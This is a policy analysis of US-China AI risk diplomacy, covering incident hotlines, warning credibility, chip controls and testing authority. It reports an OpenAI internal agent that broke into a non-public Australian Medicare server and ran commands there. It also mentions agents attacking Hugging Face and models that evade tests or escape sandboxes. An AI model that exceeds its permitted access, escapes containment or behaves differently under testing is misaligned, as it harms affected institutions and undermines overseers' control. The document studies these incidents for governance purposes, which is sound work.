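The Cold War offers an encouraging precedent. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for Permissive Action Links, locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. According to Bucknall and colleagues, both governments saw a clear benefit in preventing accidental escalation, and the early locks were simple enough for the Americans to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons.

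In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet teams each measured an underground nuclear explosion at the other's test site, which helped the governments make progress on arms control. The teams needed to know how powerful the explosion was, but not how the bomb worked. The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 similarly limited what observers could learn. It allowed countries to fly over one another's territory, but only with certified sensors whose resolution they had agreed on in advance.

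Both governments had reason to want the other's weapons to be safe, since an accidental launch could have killed people on either side. The same logic applies to methods for detecting an AI agent that is escaping control.

AI safety methods, however, are often much harder to separate from the technology they protect. A lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful, but some techniques that make an AI model follow its instructions also make it more useful. One example is training with human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers use the ratings to improve it. With a cryptographic weakness, no separation is possible, because explaining the weakness also reveals how to exploit it.

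Washington also controlled the designs of its nuclear weapons and could decide for itself what to tell Moscow. Today, private companies own much of the relevant knowledge about AI, and they may refuse to share it or may not have told the government about it. AI technology changes faster too, so rivals would need more than one exchange. A basic lock on a nuclear weapon could remain useful for years, while a method for supervising one AI model may fail on the next.

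The closest AI equivalent to the nuclear lock may be protection for model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. A thief who copies them can run the model without its developer's permission. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that countries could develop common security standards for weights while each company keeps its own defences secret, much as countries have already done for encryption equipment. The United States and China could both benefit if such standards kept powerful models away from criminals, but they would have to agree on the standards while each suspected the other of trying to steal its models.

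## Whether a warning channel for AI incidents would be used and believed

The incident channel that the United States and China agreed to create in September 2026 can help only if each government warns the other early enough and is believed. The history of hotlines gives reasons to doubt that either will happen.

### What the channel needs

Most proposals borrow from the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in 1987. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) explains that the American and Russian centres keep a secure link open day and night for short, formatted notices about arms control. An AI channel would also need staffed desks, a secure link and a message format. Because no treaty lists which AI events the two sides must report, it would need a notification threshold and an agreed first response as well.

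The people staffing the desk have to understand the message and know whom to alert. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a preview of research at IAPS, Karson and Koh suggest the State Department could lead on the American side, since it already runs the American nuclear centre. CAISI, the government's model-testing body, would supply the technical knowledge. In Beijing, the foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which reviews AI models before release. Karson and Koh prefer civilian agencies because political quarrels tend to disrupt military contacts first. But their plan gives no role to the Treasury, which led the September talks for the United States.

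The link has to be hard to cut, and its messages hard to forge. Ordinary email would be a poor choice if an AI agent were loose on government networks, because the agent might be able to read the messages or send fake ones.

The threshold is the hardest part to agree on. Karson and Koh define an AI incident as a single event in which an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly or falls into the wrong hands, and endangers life or property badly enough to require "an urgent large-scale response". This excludes slow problems, such as a model whose performance declines over months. Other fields have made such definitions less vague. Under international health rules, governments must always report a few named diseases, including smallpox. European rules for financial firms set numerical thresholds and add together related incidents that share a cause. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems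 for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, treats near misses as a separate design choice.

A fixed message format saves time and reduces translation errors. It might have fields for which system is involved, when the trouble began, which networks it has reached and how to stop it. According to Al-Sayed, agreeing on a format would also force both governments to settle technical and organisational questions before an emergency.

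The two sides might agree on how to handle the first few hours after any warning. The recipient would acknowledge it within an hour, both sides would preserve computer records, and technical staff would talk before either government accused the other. Godek and Elmgren would add a joint review after each incident.

As of early December 2026, the two governments had published none of these five parts. They had come closest to a threshold on 20 September, when Treasury Secretary Bessent said that the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security (Lim and Kok, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026). Officials may have settled more in private. They have good reason to keep the details of a secure link secret, but less reason to hide the threshold, because AI companies need to know it to report the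 right events.

According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that Washington and Beijing have not agreed which incidents to report to each other or what the recipient should do next, so one of them could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Karson and Koh agree that definitions matter but would start building the channel anyway, because waiting for each country to perfect its own reporting system could take too long.

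The Cold War offers some support for starting early. Washington and Moscow opened their hotline in 1963 and agreed only in 1971 on some of the events that called for its use. But no one in 1963 needed a definition to recognise a nuclear crisis. An official who learns that an AI agent has behaved strangely on a foreign server may not know whether that is worth a call, so LaRoche's criticism applies more strongly to AI than it would have to nuclear weapons.

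### The line between Washington and Moscow

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between President John F. Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev sometimes took many hours to arrive. The Soviet embassy in Washington sent its telegrams to the Western Union office by messenger. The two governments signed a hotline agreement in June 1963, and the line opened on 30 August. It carried typed text rather than speech, and the governments reserved it for their leaders to use in emergencies.

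The Washington-Moscow hotline's best-documented use came during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, when the two governments supported opposite sides. Miller (2020) counts twenty messages in *Nuclear Hotlines*. President Lyndon Johnson used them to assure the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the United States also wanted a ceasefire. Kosygin complained repeatedly that Israel's conduct did not match what Johnson told him. On 10 June he warned that the fighting could lead to a clash between the superpowers and a "grave catastrophe". Johnson decided he had to look tough and moved the American Sixth Fleet closer to Syria. The crisis then eased, partly because Israel had finished capturing the Golan Heights.

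The hotline probably helped in 1967, but for a few hours it also made the crisis worse. Leaders used it to apply pressure on other occasions too. Henry Kissinger wrote that during the 1971 war between India and Pakistan, he helped draft a hotline message to "keep up the pressure" on Moscow. President Jimmy Carter said he sent his toughest message as president over the line after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. According to an analysis Miller quotes, hotlines "only work if both sides trust the person on the other end" to want to end the crisis.

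Founders Pledge also studied hotlines and found little empirical evidence and high uncertainty about how well they work. Neither government has published a full list of uses, and the cases officials have disclosed may not be typical. Founders Pledge classified about 86% of the 1967 messages as attempts to manage the crisis and about 5% as threats, but these figures come from one short war. Even a complete record would not show what would have happened without the line.

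Founders Pledge also judged that new hotlines would probably add little, since the most dangerous pairs of rivals already had them. It thought researchers should first find out why China often fails to answer.

### American calls to Beijing

The United States and China have had a hotline between their leaders since 1998 and a military line, the Defense Telephone Link, since 2008. These lines have a poor record in tense moments, with one reported exception.

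| Year | Event | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade | American calls went unanswered |
| 2001 | An American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan Island | American calls went unanswered |
| 2020 | The Chinese military feared an American attack | General Mark Milley reportedly reassured his Chinese counterpart |
| 2022 | Nancy Pelosi, speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan | China cancelled related military talks and left the military line dormant |
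| 2023 | A Chinese balloon crossed the United States | The Chinese military did not connect the defence secretary's call |

One explanation for the silence is political. Karson and Koh describe China's behaviour in 2022 as part of a broader signal of displeasure, even though Beijing never formally suspended the military line. Answering the phone just after cancelling talks in protest would weaken the protest. Another explanation is that calls on the military line require 48 hours' notice, which makes it nearly useless for a fast-moving event. Beijing may also have a different idea of what a hotline is for. These are mostly outsiders' explanations, and Chinese officials might give others.

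The 2020 case is the most encouraging because China was the frightened side and the call brought news it badly wanted. A warning about a runaway American agent in a Chinese network could be just as welcome, because it would help Chinese engineers stop the damage.

But the 1999 case is closer to what an AI channel is meant to handle. The United States had harmed China, said it was an accident and wanted to explain, but Beijing did not answer. If an American AI agent shut down a Chinese hospital, Chinese leaders might again be too angry, or too worried about looking weak, to accept an explanation.

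Routine use might make it less likely that a warning goes unanswered. Karson and Koh want the two desks to exchange ordinary messages between emergencies, so that answering becomes a habit rather than a political decision. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that a notification system would require only an acknowledgement that both countries are vulnerable, not prior strategic trust. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, thought such a system was easily achievable but questioned whether the two sides would use it effectively.

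### Ruhl's proposal for an AI line

About three weeks after the Geneva talks of May 2024, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) proposed either a new hotline for AI or an explicit agreement to discuss AI incidents on the existing ones. Ruhl, who works at Founders Pledge, modeled the proposal on the 1963 hotline and the 1971 accidents agreement. The 1971 agreement covered nuclear accidents and required advance notice of some missile launches. Ruhl suggested that an AI version could require notice of major training runs and new military systems that use AI.

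He gives two examples of how the line might help. In one, an American military drone loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and the United States wants China to know that whatever the drone does next is unintended. In the other, China learns that a model from a laboratory in a third country has started to accumulate money on stock markets and is trying to reach systems linked to critical infrastructure. The two governments might then have only minutes to act together.

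Using an existing line would be quicker to arrange, but AI warnings would then face the same political interruptions, and the 48-hour rule would apply to those sent on the military line. In September 2026 the governments chose a channel specifically for AI incidents.

Governments still have to decide whether the channel should cover military events. Ruhl would include both civilian and military AI. Karson and Koh would limit the channel to shared risks, such as accidents and misuse by criminals, and handle clearly hostile acts by states elsewhere. Their narrower channel would be easier to keep out of political disputes. But when a government first finds an intruder in its networks, it often can't tell whether the event is hostile, so the channel would have to accept messages about events whose cause is still unknown.

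### How much a warning should change a government's mind

A government may have little time to interpret an AI incident. US and Chinese security experts have proposed safeguards for when leaders would have only minutes to decide whether the other government was behind an event (Baptista and Chen, 2026, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*). The danger could extend beyond computers. Al-Sayed notes that the 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to some very serious non-nuclear attacks, which might include cyberattacks.

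An example with invented figures shows what a warning can do. A state finds a foreign AI agent in its power network. Based on the evidence, it thinks there is a 70% chance of a deliberate attack and a 30% chance of an accident. It also believes that its rival would send a warning after 90% of accidents, and that in 30% of attacks the rival would falsely claim the attack was an accident.

Of 100 such intrusions, 70 would be attacks and 30 would be accidents. The rival would send honest warnings after 27 of the accidents and false ones after 21 of the attacks. A warning therefore lowers the estimated chance of an attack from 70% to about 44% (21 of 48). The rival would stay silent in the other 52 cases, 49 of which would be attacks, so silence raises the estimate to about 94%.

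The result depends heavily on the false-warning rate *f*, the share of attacks in which the rival sends a false warning. The chance of an attack after a warning is 0.7*f* / (0.7*f* + 0.27). The other figures stay the same in the table.

| False-warning rate | Chance of attack after a warning | Chance of attack after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 96% |
| 10% | 21% | 95% |
| 30% | 44% | 94% |
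| 60% | 61% | 90% |
| 90% | 70% | 70% |

Once the false-warning rate passes about 39%, an attack remains more likely than an accident even after a warning. At 90%, the rival warns as often after an attack as after an accident, so a warning gives no information about which one happened.

A rival's silence can be dangerous too. Suppose the state would retaliate only if it thought an intrusion was at least 80% likely to be an attack. Without a channel, it would put the likelihood at 70% and wait, but if a channel existed and the rival stayed silent, it would raise its estimate to 94% and retaliate. It would usually be right, but in 3 of every 100 intrusions it would retaliate for an accident that the rival had failed to report.

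A careful government would therefore ask how often its rival notices its own accidents in time to warn of them. If the rival did so in only 20% of accidents, and sent false warnings in about 7% of attacks, a warning would still lower the estimated probability of an attack to 44%. But silence would raise it only to about 73%, because most accidents would also happen without a warning. Silence would also be weaker evidence of an attack if officials sometimes ignored the line for political reasons.

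Anyone can claim that an intrusion was an accident, so a warning is more believable if it includes information an attacker would want to hide, such as which accounts the AI agent is using and how to shut it down. Sharing this information would ruin a real attack, but it might also reveal how the model works and what it can do, so the sender would have to weigh credibility against secrecy.

A government could also use the channel to ask questions, though it would learn very little from some answers. In spring 2026, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to produce a report that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The report was false, but the US military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force, according to a CNN investigation that Biddle (2026) describes in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*. China could not have warned Washington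 about an error inside an American command. If Washington had asked Beijing about the cargo, it would have learned almost nothing from a denial, because China would have denied the report whether or not it was true. An offer to let someone inspect the ship would have been far more convincing.

### The Australian incident

In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The incident shows that a notification threshold could be hard to apply.

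Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from documents released to the Australian parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent failed to get non-public data from one health agency and then turned to the Medicare service. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare.

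In that email, OpenAI said the model had found a way to run instructions on the server "without a private account or password". The model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records, personal information or credentials, or that it had deleted data or kept its access.

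Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident a "hack" on 24 September and said the model had written files to an internal server. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) noted at the time that OpenAI's published account did not confirm this. OpenAI's earlier email to the agency did mention the test file, so the two accounts were closer on this point than they seemed. Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026) reported that the agent may also have affected three other government systems.

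The incident would probably not have been notifiable under Karson and Koh's definition. It was a single event in which an AI system behaved unexpectedly, but it didn't endanger life or property in a way that required an urgent large-scale response. It is unclear whether Bessent's phrase about national security would cover it, because some officials would count any foreign agent that can run instructions on a government server, while others would ask what harm it could do with health statistics. A simpler rule, covering any unauthorised entry by an AI agent into another government's non-public systems, would clearly include it.

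There is a good case for reporting such an event, though not as an emergency. If OpenAI had noticed in June that an agent had broken into the Australian server, it might have tightened its controls before its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. An event that does little harm can still reveal a weakness that will matter more the next time. Karson and Koh's plan for routine exchanges would let the two governments report such events without raising an alarm. If the agent had entered several government systems, a rule that counts incidents with the same cause together might justify a more urgent message.

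The US-China channel would not have carried this warning, because Australia isn't part of it. If the server had belonged to a Chinese ministry, OpenAI would have had to tell the American government, which would then have told Beijing. Al-Sayed considers this reliance on companies the main weakness of the nuclear model. The nuclear centres report what governments do, whereas AI incidents begin in private companies. Some of the recent incidents became known only because companies reported them voluntarily. She argues that such a channel is pointless unless governments also regulate the companies.

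The deadline raises a similar problem. Suppose the rule allowed 72 hours. If the clock started when the agent entered the server, the deadline would have passed on 22 June, seven weeks before OpenAI is known to have recorded the incident. If it started when OpenAI recorded the incident, the warning would have been due by 15 August at the latest, and the email arrived almost four weeks after that. If it started only when the American government found out, OpenAI could have waited as long as it liked without breaking the rule. The second starting point is the most sensible, but the United States would need a law obliging companies to look for such incidents and report them promptly.

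The Australian government was slow to act on the email too. OpenAI had sent it to an address for cybersecurity tips from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later in a daily check. The prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived. A desk staffed overnight could have passed the email on within hours, but would not have shortened the twelve weeks before OpenAI sent it.

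## Whether mistrust and divided authority would keep talks from producing results

Mistrust between Washington and Beijing has so far limited what they discuss about AI more than whether they meet. Its main causes are American controls on chip exports, accusations that Chinese companies copied American models, hacking, and China's past habit of breaking off talks in protest. Even without these disputes, the two governments might struggle to carry out an agreement, because in both countries the people who can test a frontier model rarely have the power to give orders about it.

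### Chip export controls

The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, and Chinese delegates objected to such controls in Geneva in 2024. Washington kept the subject off the agenda for the September 2026 talks in New York. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the talks excluded export controls on chipmaking equipment as well as AI chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Beijing has pressed to reopen these controls more consistently than any other issue.

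The issue of chips has therefore narrowed the agenda. The narrower agenda probably made the AI talks easier to hold, but it also gave China less to gain from attending.

The latest dispute over chips began on 16 November, when the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips. Under the new rule, data centres abroad that serve companies from China and several other countries must identify their end users. Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil face extra licensing requirements because buyers might divert the chips. The rule took effect immediately, on the day President Trump left for Asia, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026).

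Trump and Xi still met three days later and talked about AI. The rule might explain why no report of the dialogue's November round had appeared by 6 December, but no official on either side has said so.

China has also limited its own access to American chips. Treasury Secretary Bessent said on 20 November that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese buyers had ordered few, AsiaOne reports. In DigiChina's May forum, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society explains that Beijing had slowed earlier purchases because officials disagreed over whether the chips would make China too dependent on the United States. An offer of more H200s might therefore win less cooperation on safety than Americans expect.

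Trump can't fully control chip policy either. The House of Representatives has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, and some senators want Congress to review licences for advanced chips. If Trump promised Xi that he would add no new controls, Congress could still impose them.

### Accusations of copying

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers to a large number of questions. This can be much cheaper than developing the same abilities independently.

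On 8 September, the NSA and two other American agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models. The six included DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, and the agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, according to Lim and Kok. China called the accusation "groundless". The New York talks still went ahead twelve days later, so any delay the accusation caused was short.

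The dispute could do more damage to the technical work. To evaluate a model, a tester may send it thousands of questions and keep the answers, which can look like distillation. Chinese researchers have argued that they can't properly assess a model's safety without access to it. Asia Society warns that people in Washington can easily interpret this argument as pressure for access to sensitive American technology. Each side could avoid the problem by testing only its own models, but it would then have to trust the other's results.

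George Chen of The Asia Group told Lim and Kok that the two governments could take up distillation at a later meeting.

### Hacking

Both governments fear AI-enabled cyberattacks, partly from each other. Asia Society says recent revelations of Chinese operations against American critical infrastructure make cyberattacks an especially sensitive subject for the dialogue. Lee describes a fear in Beijing that American companies will build powerful hacking tools and deny them to China, leaving Chinese telecoms and logistics systems exposed.

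Before the September talks, Nikkei reported that the American side planned to raise cyberattacks and the misuse of AI agents, and wanted laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. It is unclear from public accounts of the meeting whether the Americans raised these subjects. Xinhua's account, as Stanciuc describes it, listed AI among the subjects but did not mention the American proposal for incident alerts.

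In November, Bessent complained about cyberattacks using Chinese models while praising the new understanding on military AI. Hacking may therefore be a reason for talks as well as an obstacle to them, and there is no public sign that it has delayed any.

Asia Society names cybersecurity first among the subjects for early, limited steps in its summary, but suggests in its main text that chemical, biological and nuclear risks may be easier. The second suggestion seems sounder, because both governments have agencies whose work includes hacking, whereas neither gains anything if a terrorist learns to make a pathogen.

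### Breaking off talks in protest

China cancelled military talks with the United States in 2022 over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and suspended talks on nuclear arms control in July 2024 over American arms sales to the island. The 2024 suspension does not seem to have ended the AI dialogue begun in Geneva, because the two governments agreed a month later to hold another round. That round never took place, and neither government has fully explained why in public.

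As of early December 2026, neither government had announced that it was suspending the AI talks, despite the copying accusations and the new chip rule.

The trade talks have continued despite considerable hostility. China's commerce ministry counts eight rounds from 2025 to September 2026. Writing in the DigiChina forum, the sociologist Junmin Wang describes the confrontations of spring 2025 as "dizzying". The military dialogues of 2022, by contrast, ended over a single visit to Taiwan.

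One likely reason is that ending trade talks can do immediate harm, because tariffs can rise and factories can run short of minerals, while the harm from ending military talks may not appear until there is an accident. But the two cases also differ in who was president and what the dispute was about. They suggest that talks can survive disputes over trade and technology when both sides would lose something by stopping, but they give little reason to expect an AI dialogue to survive a crisis over Taiwan.

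### AI talks inside the trade talks

After the September agreement, China's commerce ministry said that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng would lead the AI dialogue within the existing mechanism for economic and trade talks.

Bessent and He Lifeng meet regularly, and both have good access to their presidents. Bessent is close to Trump. He Lifeng belongs to the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership body, and Asia Society says his network still has influence in China's economic planning commission.

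But the arrangement also ties AI safety to the timing of trade negotiations. In Kuala Lumpur in October 2025, each side agreed to pause some of its tariffs and other trade restrictions. That truce expires in January, and if it collapses, Bessent and He will have to manage a trade war and an AI dialogue at the same time. Analysts interviewed for CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) named the unfinished tariff deal and the new chip restrictions among the coming tests of the relationship.

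The talks may also simply give AI too little attention. The September round also produced a working group on agriculture, led by China's commerce ministry and the US trade representative's office. Regulators from both countries take part, and the first meeting is due by the end of 2026. For AI, the ministry named two leaders and gave a deadline for the next exchange, but mentioned no agencies or specialists.

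This difference may not reflect officials' priorities, since they have far more experience with soybeans than with frontier models. Even so, the farm group has people to do the detailed work between high-level meetings, while the AI dialogue has no publicly known equivalent.

Neither government has publicly offered a tariff concession in return for one on AI safety. So far, the link to trade has helped create the dialogue, and the only evidence that it has harmed the talks is the missing November round, which may have other causes.

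### Who can test models and who can give orders

Asia Society argues that mistrust is only part of the problem. It describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which the people who know most about testing AI models lack political or regulatory power, and those who hold that power lack the skills to evaluate the models. Both countries divide the work among many bodies.

| Task | United States | China |
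|---|---|---|
| Test frontier models | CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre; the Energy Department for nuclear risks | Shanghai AI Laboratory and a few other institutes |
| Assess security threats | NSA and the White House cyber office | Ministries of state security and public security |
| Set industrial and research policy | Commerce Department and White House science office | Planning commission and the industry and science ministries |
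| Clear AI services for release | No agency with clear legal power | Cyberspace Administration of China |
| Talk to the other government | Treasury and State Department; the National Security Council in 2024 | Commerce and foreign ministries |
| Give final approval | The president | Xi and other top party leaders |

CAISI has the American government's largest group of specialists in testing frontier models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI let it evaluate their advanced models, but they do so voluntarily, and CAISI can only make recommendations. Its political position is also weak. In April 2026, the White House forced out its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told the centre to stop publishing evaluations while the government implemented a new executive order.

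The Treasury leads the talks with China, but AI has not traditionally been its field, and Treasury Secretary Bessent has a small staff. The National Security Council could help by settling disputes between agencies, as it does on other subjects, but the Chinese commerce ministry's account of the 2026 dialogue doesn't mention the council.

Trump's executive order of 2 June partly addresses the gap. Under the order, security agencies work with CAISI on a classified test of models' hacking ability to determine which ones count as "covered frontier models". The government encourages developers of such models to provide access up to 30 days before release. Participation is voluntary, and the order focuses on cyber risks.

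Agencies have also competed for control. The White House cyber office has tried to take the lead on frontier models, while Asia Society expects the NSA to insist on a major role. Even on chips, it can be hard to tell who is in charge. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen the US export control bureau issue a rule that someone else had written.

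The NSA's reviews of unreleased models may be closing part of the gap. An agency that can both test a model and influence its release could make Americans safer. But Chinese officials would hesitate to discuss their tests with an American spy agency, and Asia Society doubts that the NSA should join the early talks.

China's main regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, has more formal power. It requires security assessments for developers of large language models and clears generative AI services. But its responsibilities centre on online content, data and algorithms, and it doesn't specialise in frontier risk. The China AI Safety and Development Association, unveiled in February 2025, is a network of existing institutions. Several of its members test models but the association itself does not, which makes it a less natural partner for CAISI than its name suggests.

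The Chinese ministries that talk to foreigners do not control AI at home. The foreign ministry relies heavily on outside experts, such as those at Tsinghua University, and lacks the rank to direct the planning commission or the security services. The commerce ministry has some influence through export controls, but more powerful bodies can overrule it in sensitive cases.

Asia Society makes a good case that authority is scattered in both countries, though it describes Chinese politics from the outside. It is less convincing when it says the Geneva channel failed mainly because generalists staffed it. MacCarthy and Schonander describe the American team there as technical experts. The change of president and the new administration's lack of interest could also have ended the channel regardless of who attended.

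### Following one testing method through both systems

Suppose Bessent gets the exchange on testing that he expects, and agrees with He Lifeng to share methods for checking whether a model can help an amateur make a pathogen. Each government would have to write down its method, approve the text for release to the other, and persuade its developers to use the method it receives.

In Washington, the Treasury would first have to ask CAISI to write the method. CAISI could probably write it, but the security agencies might object that some details would help a weapons maker. The Energy Department might also want to review it, since its nuclear agency has run classified evaluations of Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks since April 2024. If the agencies disagreed, someone at the White House would have to decide, and if nobody there wanted to, the exchange could stop for months.

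The agreed method would then have to reach the companies. CAISI could ask them to use it under their voluntary agreements. The June order would help little, because its classified test measures hacking ability, and a model could be dangerous in biology without being exceptionally good at hacking. If a company used the agreed method and got an alarming result, CAISI could advise it to delay the release but couldn't order it to.

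In Beijing, He Lifeng would have to choose a member of the safety association to write the Chinese method, since the association has no testers of its own. The Shanghai AI Laboratory is a strong candidate because it has published a framework for managing frontier risks. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence would be a harder choice, because Washington put it on an export blacklist in 2025.

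Disagreements between Chinese ministries could then stall the method. The security services might object to sharing it, while the industry ministry and the internet regulator might each want to turn it into a national standard. China could build on its AI Safety Governance Framework, updated in September 2025, which grades risks and covers biological misuse and loss of control. If the top leadership backed the test, the internet regulator could add it to the security assessment that developers already undergo.

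American and Chinese methods would therefore most likely stall at different points. An American method might stall at the companies because nobody could compel them to use it. A Chinese one might stall earlier, while ministries decided who should write and approve it, but it would have a clearer route to becoming compulsory.

Both sides would also need technical staff who could answer each other's questions. Asia Society says American officials, including CAISI's, have not engaged seriously with China's AI safety community, even at international meetings that both attended. The two groups of testers would probably need several meetings just to agree on what "amateur" means.

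### Making companies comply

The US government showed in June 2026 that it can force an AI company to act quickly. Three days after Anthropic released Fable, the government temporarily restricted foreign access to the model, and the company responded by withdrawing it from the public altogether.

But an export order controls who may use a model, whereas a safety agreement with China would probably concern how companies test models and report failures. Threatening a company with an export order might persuade it to run a test, but would be a clumsy way to enforce a routine procedure. Such threats could also discourage companies from sharing bad results with the government.

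Beijing has influenced its companies' decisions more regularly. Leading Chinese AI developers want the H200 because Chinese chips are no real substitute for some kinds of work, according to Lee, but the government held up purchases. If Beijing can keep companies from buying chips they want, it could presumably also make them run a safety test.

But Chinese companies don't always give way. The National Data Administration, a state agency set up in 2023, has tried to inventory the data companies hold, and companies have reportedly resisted because the data is commercially valuable. Test results on an unreleased model could be just as sensitive.

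The Singapore researcher Manoj Harjani expects companies on both sides to keep seeking an advantage whatever the governments agree. Lim and Kok say the proposed alert system lacks a key element, private-sector involvement. This gap would matter most for models that companies use only internally, such as the OpenAI agent that entered the Australian government server. China's clearance system is designed for services that companies offer to others, and the American government still relies largely on developers to report voluntarily what happens inside their laboratories.

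## Which channels are missing and what has been proposed

Most channels between the United States and China are used only to share views, which is one of five things a channel can do. The table shows the position in early December 2026. "Done" means participants have done it at least once, "promised" means at least one government has said publicly that it will happen, and "absent" means there is no clear public record of it.

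| Channel | Share views | Share safety methods | Warn of incidents | Agree limits | Verify limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China government dialogue and incident channel | Done | Promised | Promised | Absent | Absent |
| AI summits | Done | Absent | Absent | Promised | Absent |
| Network of AI safety institutes (without China) | Done | Done | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Done | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
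| World AI Cooperation Organization (without the US) | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| G7 (without China) | Done | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| IDAIS (unofficial) | Done | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue (unofficial) | Done | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| INHR dialogue (unofficial) | Done | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

The table leaves out military talks, the dialogue on the digital economy and agreements between allies. IDAIS scientists may well exchange methods in private, in which case their row understates how much they share.

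The three promises differ in strength. Both governments promised the incident channel in writing. Only Bessent has spoken of exchanging testing methods, according to a November report on ChinaTechNews. The promise of limits comes from the ministers' 2024 Seoul statement. China did not sign that statement, and the New Delhi declaration does not repeat the promise.

Trump told NBC on 19 November that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but added that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The table does not count these guardrails as a limit, because undefined guardrails can't restrict anyone. It also leaves out the presidents' statements on human control of weapons, because those concern military AI.

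### How many channels pass the test

Of these channels, only IDAIS clearly passes the working test for a dedicated channel. The government dialogue comes closest among the official ones. Both powers take part, and China's commerce ministry has named Bessent and He Lifeng as the dialogue's leaders. But its agenda covers benefits as well as risks, and no one has reported that the November round took place.

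The round may have taken place in Shenzhen without an announcement. In September Bessent told CNBC that senior officials would meet there in about two months to discuss AI risks and the incident channel, the Hong Kong Economic Journal reported. Officials travelling with the presidents could have held that discussion and counted it as the promised exchange, but neither government has said so.

A looser test could require only that severe risk be a regular subject and accept a promised meeting as evidence that a channel recurs. The government dialogue, the UN scientific panel and the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue would then pass along with IDAIS, raising the count to four. The INHR dialogue would be a fifth if it regularly returns to AI and biology. No channel would pass a stricter test that accepted only talks between governments, or one that required a channel to do more than share views.

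Kimmel cites a count by the research group Concordia AI of 12 unofficial dialogues on AI between China and the West. Some of the less public ones might meet the criteria, so the count of one unofficial dialogue is a minimum. The count of zero government dialogues is more reliable, because governments usually announce a regular dialogue with a rival.

### Contact between model testers

Asia Society wants a separate technical channel between the American and Chinese bodies that test AI models, overseen by diplomats and security officials. CAISI would be the obvious American member. China has no equivalent agency, so Asia Society hopes the dialogue will push Beijing to concentrate testing in a few institutes from the China AI Safety and Development Association and give them real authority. Specialists from the US Energy Department could join for nuclear and biological subjects.

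Asia Society suggests chemical, biological and nuclear misuse as an early subject. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested another at a Brookings discussion on 6 October 2026, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). He would have specialists compare ways of evaluating loss of control, including how to test models that behave differently when they detect a test. They could also discuss how to build sandboxes, closed computing environments meant to stop a model from reaching anything outside.

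Sheehan's subject is probably the better one for testers to start with. Specialists can discuss how an agent escapes a sandbox without mentioning pathogens. Also, since the attack on Hugging Face, neither side can call the danger hypothetical.

The main weakness of a testers' channel is the mismatch between the two sides. CAISI's staff work closely with American developers, while Chinese institutes do not seem to have similar access to Chinese developers or arrangements for testing models under classified conditions. The Americans might know much more about unreleased models than they could share, while the Chinese testers might have little comparable experience to offer. CAISI is also an awkward partner because it evaluates Chinese models, and Asia Society acknowledges that these assessments are sometimes politicised.

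### A standing expert group beneath the dialogue

Kimmel proposes a working group on one or two subjects, which would start with information that is easy to share and move on to technical and political cooperation. Officials would make the decisions, but companies, academics and safety organisations would supply much of the knowledge, since neither government has enough.

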